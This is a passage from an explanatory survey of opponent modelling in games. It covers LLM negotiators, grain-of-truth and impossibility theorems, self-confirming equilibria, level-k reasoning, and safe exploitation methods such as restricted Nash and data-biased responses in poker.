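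Their remedy follows the two steps of smooth fictitious play. One language model summarises the opponent's habits from past negotiations and plays the opponent's part. The agent proposes five different strategies, simulates the rest of the negotiation for each and makes the first move of the most profitable one. The simulated opponent is instructed to respond in the agent's favour when in doubt, which encourages the agent to try new things but also makes the model deliberately wrong. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting loss grows at most linearly with the model's errors over the opponent's turns. It does not grow quadratically, as it does in a long game with rewards in every round, because the agent receives a reward only once, at the end of the negotiation.

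In the main price game, the seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's limit was 63, leaving 20 to divide. To see what the simulated opponent contributes, the useful comparison is with a simpler method, in which a language model just scores the five candidates. The table gives each method's gain over the unaided model, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Buyer: scoring | Buyer: simulated opponent | Seller: scoring | Seller: simulated opponent |
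|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.7 | +3.0 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3 | +4.1 | +10.0 | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | −1.8 | +4.8 | +10.6 | +14.7 |

Simulation clearly helped buyers. For Claude and Qwen3 as sellers, the additional gain from simulation was well within the reported uncertainty of about 2 points, so most of the improvement came from considering several options. In a second game, where the agents exchanged resources, simulation did best in most cases, but Llama gained less from it than from plain scoring in one of the two seats.

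In *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes down its model of the opponent. After each of the opponent's moves, the language model suggests what might have led from the situation to the move, such as a belief about what the others would do. The system stores these suggestions as a graph, with arrows from observations through intermediate steps to actions, and drops steps that rarely recur. To predict the next move, the language model works through the graph in order, using examples of earlier reasoning that led to correct predictions.

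One test was a game in which players pick a number from 1 to 100 and the closest to 80% of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 should pick 40, someone who expects others to reason that way should pick 32, and so on. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Cao and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time against an opponent that reasoned step by step. The error is the deviation of the predicted from the actual choice:

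| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With a fixed graph from observations to action | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With rarely used steps removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
| With examples of earlier reasoning | 25.3% | 0.61 |

As in the Triangle Game, prediction error and payoff do not change in proportion. Adding intermediate steps reduced the error by only 3.3 percentage points but raised the win rate by 0.32.

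In the same game, assuming a depth of reasoning worked less well against varied opponents. Prompting for level-k reasoning won 84% of games against an unaided language model, slightly more than the graph method's 80%. Against a mixture of differently prompted opponents, it won 42%, while the graph method won 64%.

The graph also helped weaker models. When Llama 3 8B used the graph and examples that GPT-4o had built, its win rate against the same opponent rose from 0.07 to 0.31. But good predictions don't show that the graph describes how the opponent decides. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that its arrows are dependencies inferred from observation, not verified causes. The system also keeps an example whenever the final prediction was correct, so it records a wrong explanation as a success if that explanation happens to predict the right number.

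## When the real co-player is not among the models considered

Bayes' rule only redistributes belief among the types that an agent started with. If the real co-player is one of them, which is hard to ensure, the agent can usually learn to predict its play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that agents who learn about each other in this way will also end up close to an equilibrium.

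### What a grain of truth guarantees

Kalai and Lehrer consider a game that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every action after each round and begins with a belief about the others' policies. It plays a best response to that belief and updates it by Bayes' rule. Their theorem requires each belief to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the others' actual policies. The players' predictions then become arbitrarily accurate. From some round on, play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its policy.

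The part about prediction has a short explanation. Suppose an agent gives the real policy a prior probability of w. The probability it assigns to any history is a weighted average over its hypotheses, and the real policy contributes a share w, so

believed probability of a history ≥ w × real probability of that history

Each bad prediction tends to lower the left side relative to the right, so the inequality limits how many there can be. If we measure each round's error by the expected logarithm of the ratio of real to believed probability, the errors over an infinite game add up to at most ln(1/w). A round in which the prediction is off by a total variation distance of 0.1 or more adds at least 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 to this sum. With a prior w of one in a thousand, the sum is at most about 6.9, so the agent should expect at most about 345 rounds with errors that large, however long the game lasts.

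Once agents predict each other accurately, their best responses to those predictions are nearly best responses to the real policies, so together they form an approximate equilibrium. That equilibrium may still be a poor one, such as permanent mutual defection in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Why the condition is hard to meet

Every player in the theorem best-responds to a belief about the others. An agent's hypotheses must therefore include an opponent who is modelling the agent, which brings back the regress of players predicting each other's predictions. Running a copy of the opponent's program doesn't avoid this regress, because if the opponent does the same, neither simulation ever finishes.

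The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. A set with one equilibrium policy per player contains these best responses, but it leaves the players nothing to learn. The set of all policies is too big, because no prior can give a positive probability to each of uncountably many policies.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small set of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains a best response to any belief about which of them the co-player follows. Each policy cooperates until a chosen round, or until the co-player defects, and then defects forever. The set also includes a policy that never defects first. An agent's best response is to cooperate until the danger of betrayal is too great and then defect for good, which is another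 policy in the set.

Adding tit-for-tat to the set removes the grain of truth. An agent that has defected, and thinks its co-player may be playing tit-for-tat, can find it worthwhile to cooperate again to test this. None of the original policies does this, and neither does tit-for-tat, which waits for the other side to cooperate first. The agent's best response is then outside the set, so a co-player that considers only policies in the set gives it zero probability.

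### Two impossibility theorems

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that this trouble is widespread. His theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the rest, and in which a player whose move is known in advance does worse than one who knows the other's move. Matching pennies is such a game. The prisoner's dilemma is not, because defecting is always better in a single round, which is why it could supply the small example above. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), lists four conditions that no set of policies can satisfy together in these games:

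1. Learnability: each agent learns to predict the other's actions.
2. Caution and symmetry: if the set contains a policy, it also contains simple variations, such as the same policy with the actions renamed.
3. Purity: for every policy in the set that randomises, the set contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
4. Consistency: each agent always has an ε-best response in the set.

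Matching pennies shows how these conditions conflict. Take the player who wins when the coins match. By consistency it has a nearly best response in the set, and by purity it has a deterministic one. The history fully determines what a deterministic policy does next, so an opponent can work out the player's move and play the opposite. This opponent's policy is also in the set by symmetry, since it is the player's own policy with heads and tails swapped. The player loses every round against it. Yet by learnability the player comes to predict the opponent's coin and could then win every round, so its policy was far from a best response. The opponent that beat fictitious play in every round also predicted its move and played the opposite.

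Foster and Young reached a similar conclusion from different premises in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). Their players are perfectly rational, so they never choose an action that they predict will be even slightly worse than another. They are unsure of each other's payoffs, which include a small random amount drawn from a continuous range, and they learn about each other only from observed actions. Foster and Young prove that in some games such players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

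In matching pennies, a perfectly rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff. After any given history, the player predicts a specific probability that its opponent will play heads, and the chance that a randomly altered payoff produces an exact tie at that probability is zero. The player's next move is therefore deterministic. An opponent that had learned to predict this move would exploit it, and a player that expected to be exploited would choose differently. As a result, the predicted probability of an action differs substantially from the real one a positive fraction of the time. The theorem requires exact rationality, so it doesn't apply to smooth fictitious play, for example, which sometimes picks the slightly worse action because of its noise.

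### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a large set with a grain of truth by giving every agent access to the same hypothetical device, a reflective oracle. An agent can ask the oracle whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above p, and the oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. The program may itself consult the oracle, so an agent can ask about opponents who are asking about the agent, without any of them having to simulate another.

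Letting programs query an oracle about their own output normally leads to paradox. A program could query whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then do the opposite of the answer. A reflective oracle avoids this because, when the query is whether a program outputs 1 with probability above p, it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. In this example p is 1/2, so if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is wrong. The random answers also allow mixed strategies, since an agent with two equally good actions can use them to choose between the two.

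Leike and colleagues prove that the policies an agent can compute with such an oracle include every ordinary computable policy and the best responses to a wide range of priors over these same policies. So each agent can give positive probability to opponents as sophisticated as itself.

A grain of truth is not enough if the agents must also discover what game they are in. Leike and colleagues construct two agents who don't know that they are playing matching pennies. Each has a prior that makes it very probable that departing from a fixed routine will end all future reward. One plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two rounds in three and the second wins the rest. Neither ever discovers that it could win every round by changing its routine.

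Thompson sampling avoids this. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. This makes it try actions that a strict best-responder would avoid. If all the agents use Thompson sampling, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1 in any computable game, even one they don't know at the start.

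In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) return to Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, a repeated game that the players know. The 2016 paper had claimed convergence in this setting without a full proof. Wyeth and colleagues construct a suitable prior and prove that ordinary Bayesian players converge without Thompson sampling. They also correct the earlier claim that each player must know that the others are Bayesian.

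Neither solution contradicts the impossibility theorems, because each theorem relies on a premise that fails here. The set violates Nachbar's purity condition because it contains a policy that uses the oracle in round t to do the opposite of the t-th program on a list of all programs, so every deterministic policy in the set eventually takes an action that this policy never takes. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can be altered by arbitrary real numbers, which this setting rules out. The oracle can also influence the agents' beliefs just enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

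This approach requires a reflective oracle, which no program can compute. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of provisional answers that converges on the right one, but nobody can tell how close it has come. Wyeth and colleagues also doubt that separate players would all use the same oracle, though they suggest that members of a common culture might come close.

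Even with the oracle, learning could be slow. One natural prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each additional bit in its shortest description. An opponent that takes 1,000 bits to describe then has a prior probability of about 2^(−1000), and the earlier bound allows prediction errors of 0.1 or more in roughly 35,000 rounds.

### Wrong models that survive unlimited data

Practical agents model co-players with short lists of candidates or simple formulas, so their models are usually misspecified. More data corrects some of the resulting errors, but others persist because the agent never takes the actions that would reveal them.

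Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described such situations in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). Each player best-responds to beliefs that are correct about everything that happens in play but can be wrong about what would follow an action that nobody takes. The Thompson-sampling agents of Leike and colleagues have the same limitation, since they generally don't learn to predict behaviour in situations that never arise.

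Michael Wellman and Junling Hu studied a closely related idea in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning* (1998). In a conjectural equilibrium, every agent's expectations come true and every agent responds optimally to them. Wellman and Hu simulated traders exchanging goods, one of whom learned a model of how the others responded to its actions. The system reliably converged, but the outcome depended heavily on the learner's initial beliefs. From some starting points, the learner was worse off than if it had never modelled the others.

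A small example, not from the cited work, shows how this can happen. A seller can sell q units at a price of 12 − q each, and producing them costs q²/2. The seller believes that each additional unit lowers the price by some fixed amount, and it adjusts the rest of its model until the predicted price matches the observed price.

| Believed fall in price per unit | Units sold | Predicted and actual price | Profit |
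|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (buyers' response ignored) | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 (correct) | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 10.5 |

In every row the seller's forecast is right and its choice is optimal given its beliefs. A seller that believes the price falls by 10 per unit sells only one unit, sees the price of 11 that it expected and has no reason to sell more. It earns 7.5 less than a seller that takes the price as given. Selling two units even once would reveal the error, because the price would fall to 10 instead of 1.

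Other errors persist even when the agent's observations clearly contradict its model. Suppose the agent considers only the rock-heavy and scissors-heavy types from earlier, but the opponent really plays rock 30% of the time, paper 50% and scissors 20%. After 1,000 rounds the agent has typically seen 100 more rocks than scissors, so the odds favour the rock-heavy type by around 2^100 to 1. Almost certain of this false model, the agent plays paper and earns an average of 0.1 a round, when scissors would have earned 0.2.

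Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo's *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (2016) defines an equilibrium based on this behaviour. Each player best-responds to whichever of its hypotheses is closest to the data, using the same logarithmic measure of error as the grain-of-truth bound, and the data depend on how everyone plays. A player's beliefs may not match everything it observes, as they would in a self-confirming equilibrium, but none of its other hypotheses fits better. The agent in the example could notice that its opponent plays paper twice as often as predicted, or that its own payoff is 0.1 a round instead of 0.25.

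### Tit-for-tat mistaken for always-defect

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can make an especially damaging self-confirming error by mistaking tit-for-tat for always-defect, as in the 100-round game earlier. The agent's own defections make the two policies look identical from round 2 onwards. Over 30 rounds it earns 5 + 29 = 34, whereas constant cooperation would have earned 90. At least one language model has also made this error.

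An agent that considered both tit-for-tat and always-defect, and took its observations at face value, would rule out always-defect as soon as its co-player cooperated in round 1. An agent can still mistake a tit-for-tat player for one that always defects if tit-for-tat isn't among the models it considers, if it dismisses the first cooperation as a slip, or if it started watching only after the defections had begun.

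The agent can test its belief by cooperating in round 2, defecting again in round 3 and observing what its co-player does in round 3. If the co-player always defects, the agent loses only one point by testing, because it gets 0 in round 2 instead of 1. If the co-player plays tit-for-tat, it cooperates in round 3, and the agent can cooperate from round 4 on. The agent's payoffs are then 5, 0, 5 and 0, followed by 3 in each of the remaining 26 rounds. The total is 88, which is 54 more than it would get by always defecting.

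The test is therefore worth making if the agent gives tit-for-tat a probability above 1/55, or less than 2%. Even in round 29, the test gains 3 points against tit-for-tat, so a probability above 25% is enough. An agent will never run the test if it best-responds only to its most likely hypothesis or gives tit-for-tat no probability. The test also cannot restore cooperation with a grim co-player, who never forgives a defection. The agent would lose a point and the co-player would keep defecting, although it would have cooperated throughout if the agent had not defected first.

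The agent also needs a model that can represent how the co-player responds to its actions. In *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018) paired a tit-for-tat player with learners that predicted its moves by counting its past ones. A learner without memory led the tit-for-tat player to defect, while a learner that kept separate counts for each outcome of the previous round learned to cooperate.

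### Overrating an opponent's depth of reasoning

An agent that assumes its co-player reasons at a fixed level can exclude the real co-player by setting that level too high. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, using a game where a learner chooses between two boxes, one worth +50 and the other −50. The opponent decides which is which and tries to put the reward in the box the learner won't choose. A level-3 learner, which assumes a level-2 opponent, exploited a level-2 opponent. It failed to exploit a less sophisticated level-1 opponent because it was preparing for moves that opponent didn't make.

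Gallego and colleagues then gave the learner models of opponents at both levels and let it update its belief about which it was facing. The learner assigned most of the probability to the correct level, which solved the problem. They advise starting at a low level, trying the next one up for a while, and keeping it only if rewards improve.

Some wrong models in these experiments worked well. One opponent kept a running average of the learner's past choices and put the reward in the box chosen less often. A level-2 learner, which wrongly took this opponent for a level-1 reinforcement learner, earned about 40 out of a possible 50 per round, while a learner without an opponent model earned about −20. The level-2 learner only needed to predict which box the opponent would use, and it could do this despite being wrong about how the opponent worked.

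The level-2 learner did badly in a repeated game of chicken, where each player either yields or holds firm. A player who yields to a firm opponent gets −2, and if both hold firm they each get −4. The level-2 learner predicted that its opponent would eventually yield. But the opponent used LOQA, a method designed to steer what its co-player learns, and never yielded, so both were stuck at −4. A learner with a mixture of opponent models inferred that the opponent was committed to holding firm and yielded, which cut its loss to 2 a round, the best it could do against this opponent.

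The mixture also did well against the agents that Yu and colleagues had used to test their own multi-level method. The game was matching pennies, where equilibrium play earns 0 on average:

| Opponent | Yu and colleagues' method | Mixture of a counting model and a level-1 model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | about 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Naive learner | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Learner that models the agent | 0.14 | 0.86 |

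Both methods weight several models by how well they predict, so the gap in the last row comes from other differences in how the methods build and use those models.

An agent can also earn more by responding to its whole belief about the opponent's level than by responding only to the most likely level. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, level 0 plays rock, level 1 paper and level 2 scissors. If an agent assigns these levels probabilities of 40%, 25% and 35%, level 0 is the most likely, and the best response to it is paper, which earns 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 on average. Rock is the best response to the whole belief and earns 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, twice as much.

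Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, measured the benefit of a matching policy in a simulated chase on a 25-by-25 grid. Two pursuers hunted an evader that was often hidden behind obstacles. The evader reasoned at one of nine levels, and the pursuers had nine policies, one trained against each level. When the pursuers' policy matched the evader's level from the start, their win rate was 32% better on average than with the alternatives.

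One controller estimated the evader's level at every step and used the matching policy. Another chose among the same nine policies but learned only from the final result, without trying to identify the level. The second controller earned 11.2% more than the best version of the first, and 19.8% more than a version whose classifier had trained only on games where the pursuers never switched policy. That classifier's accuracy began to fall after about five steps because the controller's switching led to situations unlike those in the training data.

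Better classification would not have closed the gap. Kalanther and colleagues started the pursuers under another controller, then revealed the evader's true level and switched the pursuers to the matching policy. The later the switch, the worse the pursuers did, and after a long enough delay they did worse than the controller that never identified the level. Each policy had learned to play from the start of a game against one kind of evader, so it could be a poor choice for finishing a game that other policies had started.

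## Deciding how far to act on the model

An agent with a model must still decide how far to rely on it. It can play a full best response, ignore the model and play an equilibrium, or choose something in between. The safest policy doesn't always win a competition. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) point out that programs that lost to some opponents had recently won the total-winnings event at the annual computer poker competition two years in a row, because they took the most from the weakest players.

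An agent has reason to be cautious because the real opponent may not be among its hypotheses, or may be about to change. Uncertainty about which hypothesis is right does not by itself make the agent cautious. Ganzfried and Sun prove that an agent's expected payoff under a belief spread over many opponent policies equals its payoff against the single policy that averages them. If an agent thinks its opponent plays rock either 40% or 60% of the time, with equal probability, it should choose its next move as if it were sure of 50%.

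### Limiting exploitability

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a policy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. Their agent plays whichever ε-safe policy earns the most against its model of the opponent.

Against the modelled rock-heavy opponent (50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors), always playing paper gains 0.25 a round but has an exploitability of 1. If the agent accepts an exploitability of only 1/3, the simplest policy is to play paper with probability 1/3 and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. This earns a third of the full gain, or 0.083 a round. Playing rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3 is better, because it earns 0.167 with the same exploitability.

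| Exploitability allowed | Best policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Gain against the model | Gain from mixing equilibrium play with paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 2/3 | 1/6, 5/6, 0 | 0.208 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The mixture does worse because it still plays scissors 2/9 of the time, and scissors is the worst action against a rock-heavy player. The better policy drops scissors first and keeps rock, which offsets some of paper's losses if the opponent turns to scissors. If the opponent turns out to be scissors-heavy, the better policy loses 0.083 a round, compared with 0.25 for always playing paper.

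The agent gets two thirds of the available gain by accepting the first third of the exploitability. The trade-off curve has a similar shape in many larger games, so an agent can often become much safer by giving up a little of its gain.

### The restricted Nash response

Finding the best ε-safe policy directly is easy in rock-paper-scissors but was impractical in even moderately large games. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found an indirect way:

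1. Take the opponent model and choose a trust level p between 0 and 1.
2. Set up a modified game in which a hidden draw comes before each hand. With probability p, the opponent has to follow the model. Otherwise it can play however it likes.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of the modified game. The agent's half of it is the restricted Nash response.

The agent plays an ordinary equilibrium when p is 0 and a full best response when p is 1. The modified game is still two-player and zero-sum, so the usual equilibrium-finding programs can solve it.

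With the rock-heavy model and p = 0.75, the free part of the opponent plays scissors 7/12 of the time and paper 5/12 in equilibrium. Together, the model and the free part play rock 37.5% of the time, paper 29.2% and scissors 33.3%. Against that mix, rock and paper each earn 0.042 and scissors loses 0.083, so the agent never plays scissors. It plays rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3, because any other split would let the free part of the opponent do better by switching entirely to paper or to scissors. This policy is in the middle row of the table.

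It is no coincidence that the two methods agree. When the opponent is free, it does as much damage as it can, so the agent is in effect choosing the policy that maximises

p × (gain against the model) − (1 − p) × (exploitability)

Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response with p above 0 is the best response to the model among policies that are no more exploitable than it is. If another such policy gained more against the model, its total would be higher, so the restricted Nash response could not have maximized the total.

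The trust level p is hard to set directly, however, because changing it can have no effect or a large one. In the rock-heavy example, the agent plays the equilibrium for every p below 2/3, the intermediate policy for p between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper above 8/9. A small increase in p around 8/9 triples the exploitability. It usually makes more sense to choose an acceptable level of exploitability and then find the p that produces it, as Johanson and colleagues did in their main experiment.

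Ganzfried and Sun object that the method assumes too strong an opponent. An agent that is fairly confident in its model has little reason to plan for a perfect adversary, and they would rather test how a policy performs when the opponent differs slightly from the model. Their criterion suits errors that come from small samples, but it does not protect against an opponent who deliberately misleads the agent, since that opponent's later play may be nothing like the model.

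### The first tests in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes that was then far too large to solve. They built each opponent model by watching a program play, typically for 5 million hands, and counting its actions in a simplified version of the game. They then computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to each model, choosing p so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 in the simplified game.

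The figures below are in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. The averages cover all eight opponents in the tournament, including the modelled one.

| Modelled opponent | Best response: against it | Best response: average | Restricted response: against it | Restricted response: average | Near-equilibrium program: against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
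| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |

The best responses won heavily against the opponents they were built for and generally lost to the others. A60, a failed experiment that a near-equilibrium program beat easily, still beat every best response except the one built for it. Winnings could fall even when the modelled program was closely related to the actual opponent. S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run, but the best response to S1399 won only 75 against S1239, compared with 106 for the best response to S1239. With restricted responses, using the wrong one of these two models reduced winnings by only 6.

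The restricted responses kept much of the gain and rarely lost by much. But across the whole field, they did not do clearly better than the near-equilibrium program, which averaged 56. Their advantage depended on meeting the opponent they were built for, or one with similar weaknesses.

Johanson and colleagues let an agent choose among four counter-strategies during each 1,000-hand match, based on which had been winning the most. Against two competition programs that none of the models was based on, an agent choosing among restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program did, while an agent choosing among best responses did poorly. The best-response agent's good average against the four modelled opponents came entirely from its winnings against A80.

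### Trusting the model where there are observations

Using a single trust level means treating every prediction as equally reliable, but in poker an observer sees thousands of opening bets for each rare late decision, and some situations never come up. The 2007 models predicted by default that the opponent would call in those situations.

Johanson and Bowling showed the damage this can do, using an overly aggressive program modelled on one called Orange. As p rose, restricted responses did better against the model of Orange but eventually worse against Orange itself. When the model was built from fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the agent more exploitable and reduced its winnings. Even a million games of Orange playing against itself were no use, because Orange avoided some situations and its play there had to be guessed. The data had to come from games against a program that never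 folded, which forced Orange into a wide range of situations.

Their remedy, the data-biased response, sets a separate trust level for each situation. If the agent has seen the opponent act n times in a situation, one version sets the trust level there to

maximum trust × n / (s + n)

where s is a constant that controls how quickly trust grows. In situations that the agent has never observed, the trust level is 0 and the opponent is free to do its worst. The agent then solves the modified game as before.

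Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so p in the formula depends only on the length of the record. With s = 10 and a maximum trust of 1, an agent whose observations matched the rock-heavy frequencies exactly would play the equilibrium until round 20, the intermediate policy until round 80, and always paper after that.

In the Orange experiments, data-biased responses worked with any amount of data. After 100 or 1,000 games they gained very little, but they also became only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum trust was below 1. They could learn from Orange's games against itself, though less well than from games against the never-folding program. One version applied the maximum trust to any situation the agent had seen even once, and it still performed worse against Orange as that maximum rose, so small samples caused problems even without guesses about unseen situations.

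The formula measures how much the agent has seen, not whether the opponent still plays the way it did. After 80 rounds against an opponent who mostly plays rock, the agent in the example above plays only paper, and an opponent who had been setting a trap could exploit this by switching to scissors.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent can also base how much risk it takes on its results so far. In 2015 Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a rule for doing this in repeated zero-sum games. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) summarises the rule as tracking the profit from the opponent's mistakes and risking at most that amount. If the opponent turns out to be setting a trap, the agent can lose only that profit, so its expected total over the whole match is still at least what equilibrium play guarantees.

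The profit has to come from the opponent's mistakes, since an agent that staked its lucky wins would lose the guarantee. In poker, an opponent who folds an unbeatable hand gives chips away even to an agent playing an equilibrium, and the agent can then risk that gain by deviating from the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, equilibrium play breaks even on average against every opponent, so an agent that followed the rule strictly would never build up an allowance and could never start playing more paper.

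McCracken and Bowling had used a looser rule in 2004 that avoids this problem. Their agent receives a small free allowance each round, and the allowance also rises or falls with its results:

next ε = current ε + free allowance + (expected payoff of the agent's policy against the opponent's actual move − value of the game)

In rock-paper-scissors, the free allowance in round t is 1/t. The agent starts with ε = 1, so it can play anything in the first round. If it plays paper and the opponent plays scissors, its allowance for round 2 is 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 1/2. If the opponent plays rock, the allowance is 2.5, which is more than the agent could lose in a round. Over 1,000 rounds the free allowances add up to about 7.5, so the agent can lose at most that much in expectation, and its average loss per round tends to zero as the match goes on.

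McCracken and Bowling added this rule to each of the 24 opponent-modelling programs from an international rock-paper-scissors competition. Every program played 1,000 rounds against each of the others, and they repeated the tournament 50 times for each modified program. Fifteen programs scored significantly higher with the rule, and none scored significantly lower. All 24 had positive totals when they used the rule, including five that had negative totals without it. The weakest modellers improved the most. A program that played at random, and so could not be exploited, came only 20th out of 25 in the original tournament.

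Most such rules need an exact equilibrium to measure safety against, but for the largest games only approximations are available. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) extends the approach to approximate equilibria. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) instead defines a weaker standard, "adaptation safety", which requires only that trying to exploit others not make an agent more exploitable itself.

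### Games too large to solve in advance

Computing a restricted response for the whole game is impossible when the game is very large. Programs for such games search a few moves ahead and estimate what will happen after that. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) combines this kind of search with restricted responses. The estimates are based on perfect play by both players beyond the search limit, so the agent cannot plan to exploit later mistakes.

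Milec and colleagues' 2025 method removes this limitation. At the edge of the search, each player chooses from a short list of complete policies for the rest of the game. In the branch where the opponent must follow the model, the model replaces the opponent's list, so the agent takes the opponent's later mistakes into account.

A four-square game of Battleships shows the difference. Each player hides one single-square ship, and the opponent always shoots at the top-left corner last, so an agent that hides its ship there always wins. The 2025 method found this placement by looking one opponent move ahead. The 2021 method had to look three moves ahead to find it, and with one or two it won only 25% of games, no better than equilibrium play.

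The new method also chose the right corner on a 5-by-5 board, where there are more than 10^50 possible sequences of play. In Leduc poker, with both methods trusting the model completely, it won 4.2 per hand against an opponent with a late weakness, while the older method won 1. Against randomly generated opponents it won only slightly more, 2.54 to 2.48. But its list of policies for Leduc poker had only two entries, one timid and one aggressive, and with so short a list no trust level gave a completely safe policy. A restricted response computed on the whole game doesn't have this problem.

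### Raising trust as confidence grows

All these methods get their safety from the way they build the response. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, published in July 2026, instead check each finished policy before the agent plays it. Their agent starts with the equilibrium and repeats the following steps at six points in an 800-hand match:

1. It groups similar situations together and counts the opponent's actions in each group.
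2. It puts a confidence interval around each frequency. It treats a difference from equilibrium play as real only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The chance of even one false alarm in the match is at most 5%, under some simplifying assumptions.
3. It builds a model from the confirmed differences, using the smallest deviation that each interval allows.
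4. It computes restricted responses to this model, starting from its current trust level and moving up by at most two steps.
5. It calculates the exact exploitability of each one and rejects any that exceeds a fixed budget.

The fifth step doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can cost the agent winnings but can't push it over its budget.

Li and Huang tested the agent on Leduc poker against 24 scripted opponents, ten times each, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. They compared it with three alternatives. The first played the equilibrium, occasionally tried out a suspected weakness, and switched to a full best response only once its winnings confirmed the weakness. The second and third used the same model as the new agent. The second mixed equilibrium play with a best response in equal parts, and the third played a restricted response with p fixed at 0.5.

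| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability of any policy played |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for proof, then best-responds | 0.034 | not checked |
| Half equilibrium, half best response | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Trust rises with confidence | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response to the real opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

As in rock-paper-scissors, the simple mixture offered a poor trade-off between gain and exploitability. It gained slightly more than the new method but was almost 14 times as exploitable. The fixed restricted response came close to the new method on both measures, so adjusting the trust level added little to the gain. Adjusting it mainly improved reliability, since nobody could know in advance that 0.5 would be safe. On a smaller set of opponents, fixing p at 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%.

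Li and Huang also tried to trap the agent. One opponent showed an obvious weakness until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to its own best response. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, while a version without a budget lost 1.25. In 36,000 hands of adversarial tests across three games, the expected loss never exceeded the limit calculated in advance.

This caution made the agent slow to act, and it collected less than a fifth of what it would have earned with a perfect model. Small deviations spread over many decisions were especially hard to confirm, because confirming one can take around a thousand observations of similar situations, and 800 hands provide only tens. The agent acted against only 1 of 12 such opponents in 800 hands, and against 7 of the 12 in 5,000 hands. In a larger version of Leduc poker, three opponents each made a blunder worth at least 1.3 chips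 a hand to a perfect exploiter. Each blunder occurred in a situation so rare that the agent never confirmed it and gained nothing.

The budget also applies to each hand separately, so an agent allowed to lose 0.15 chips a hand could lose 120 chips in expectation over 800 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule instead limits the total loss for the match. The check requires an exact worst-case calculation, which takes a few milliseconds in Leduc poker but is infeasible in the largest games.

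### Where the guarantee holds

In two-player zero-sum games, a safe strategy can still lose on average, because safety is measured against the value of the game, which can be negative for one player. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a bet per hand when both players play perfectly.

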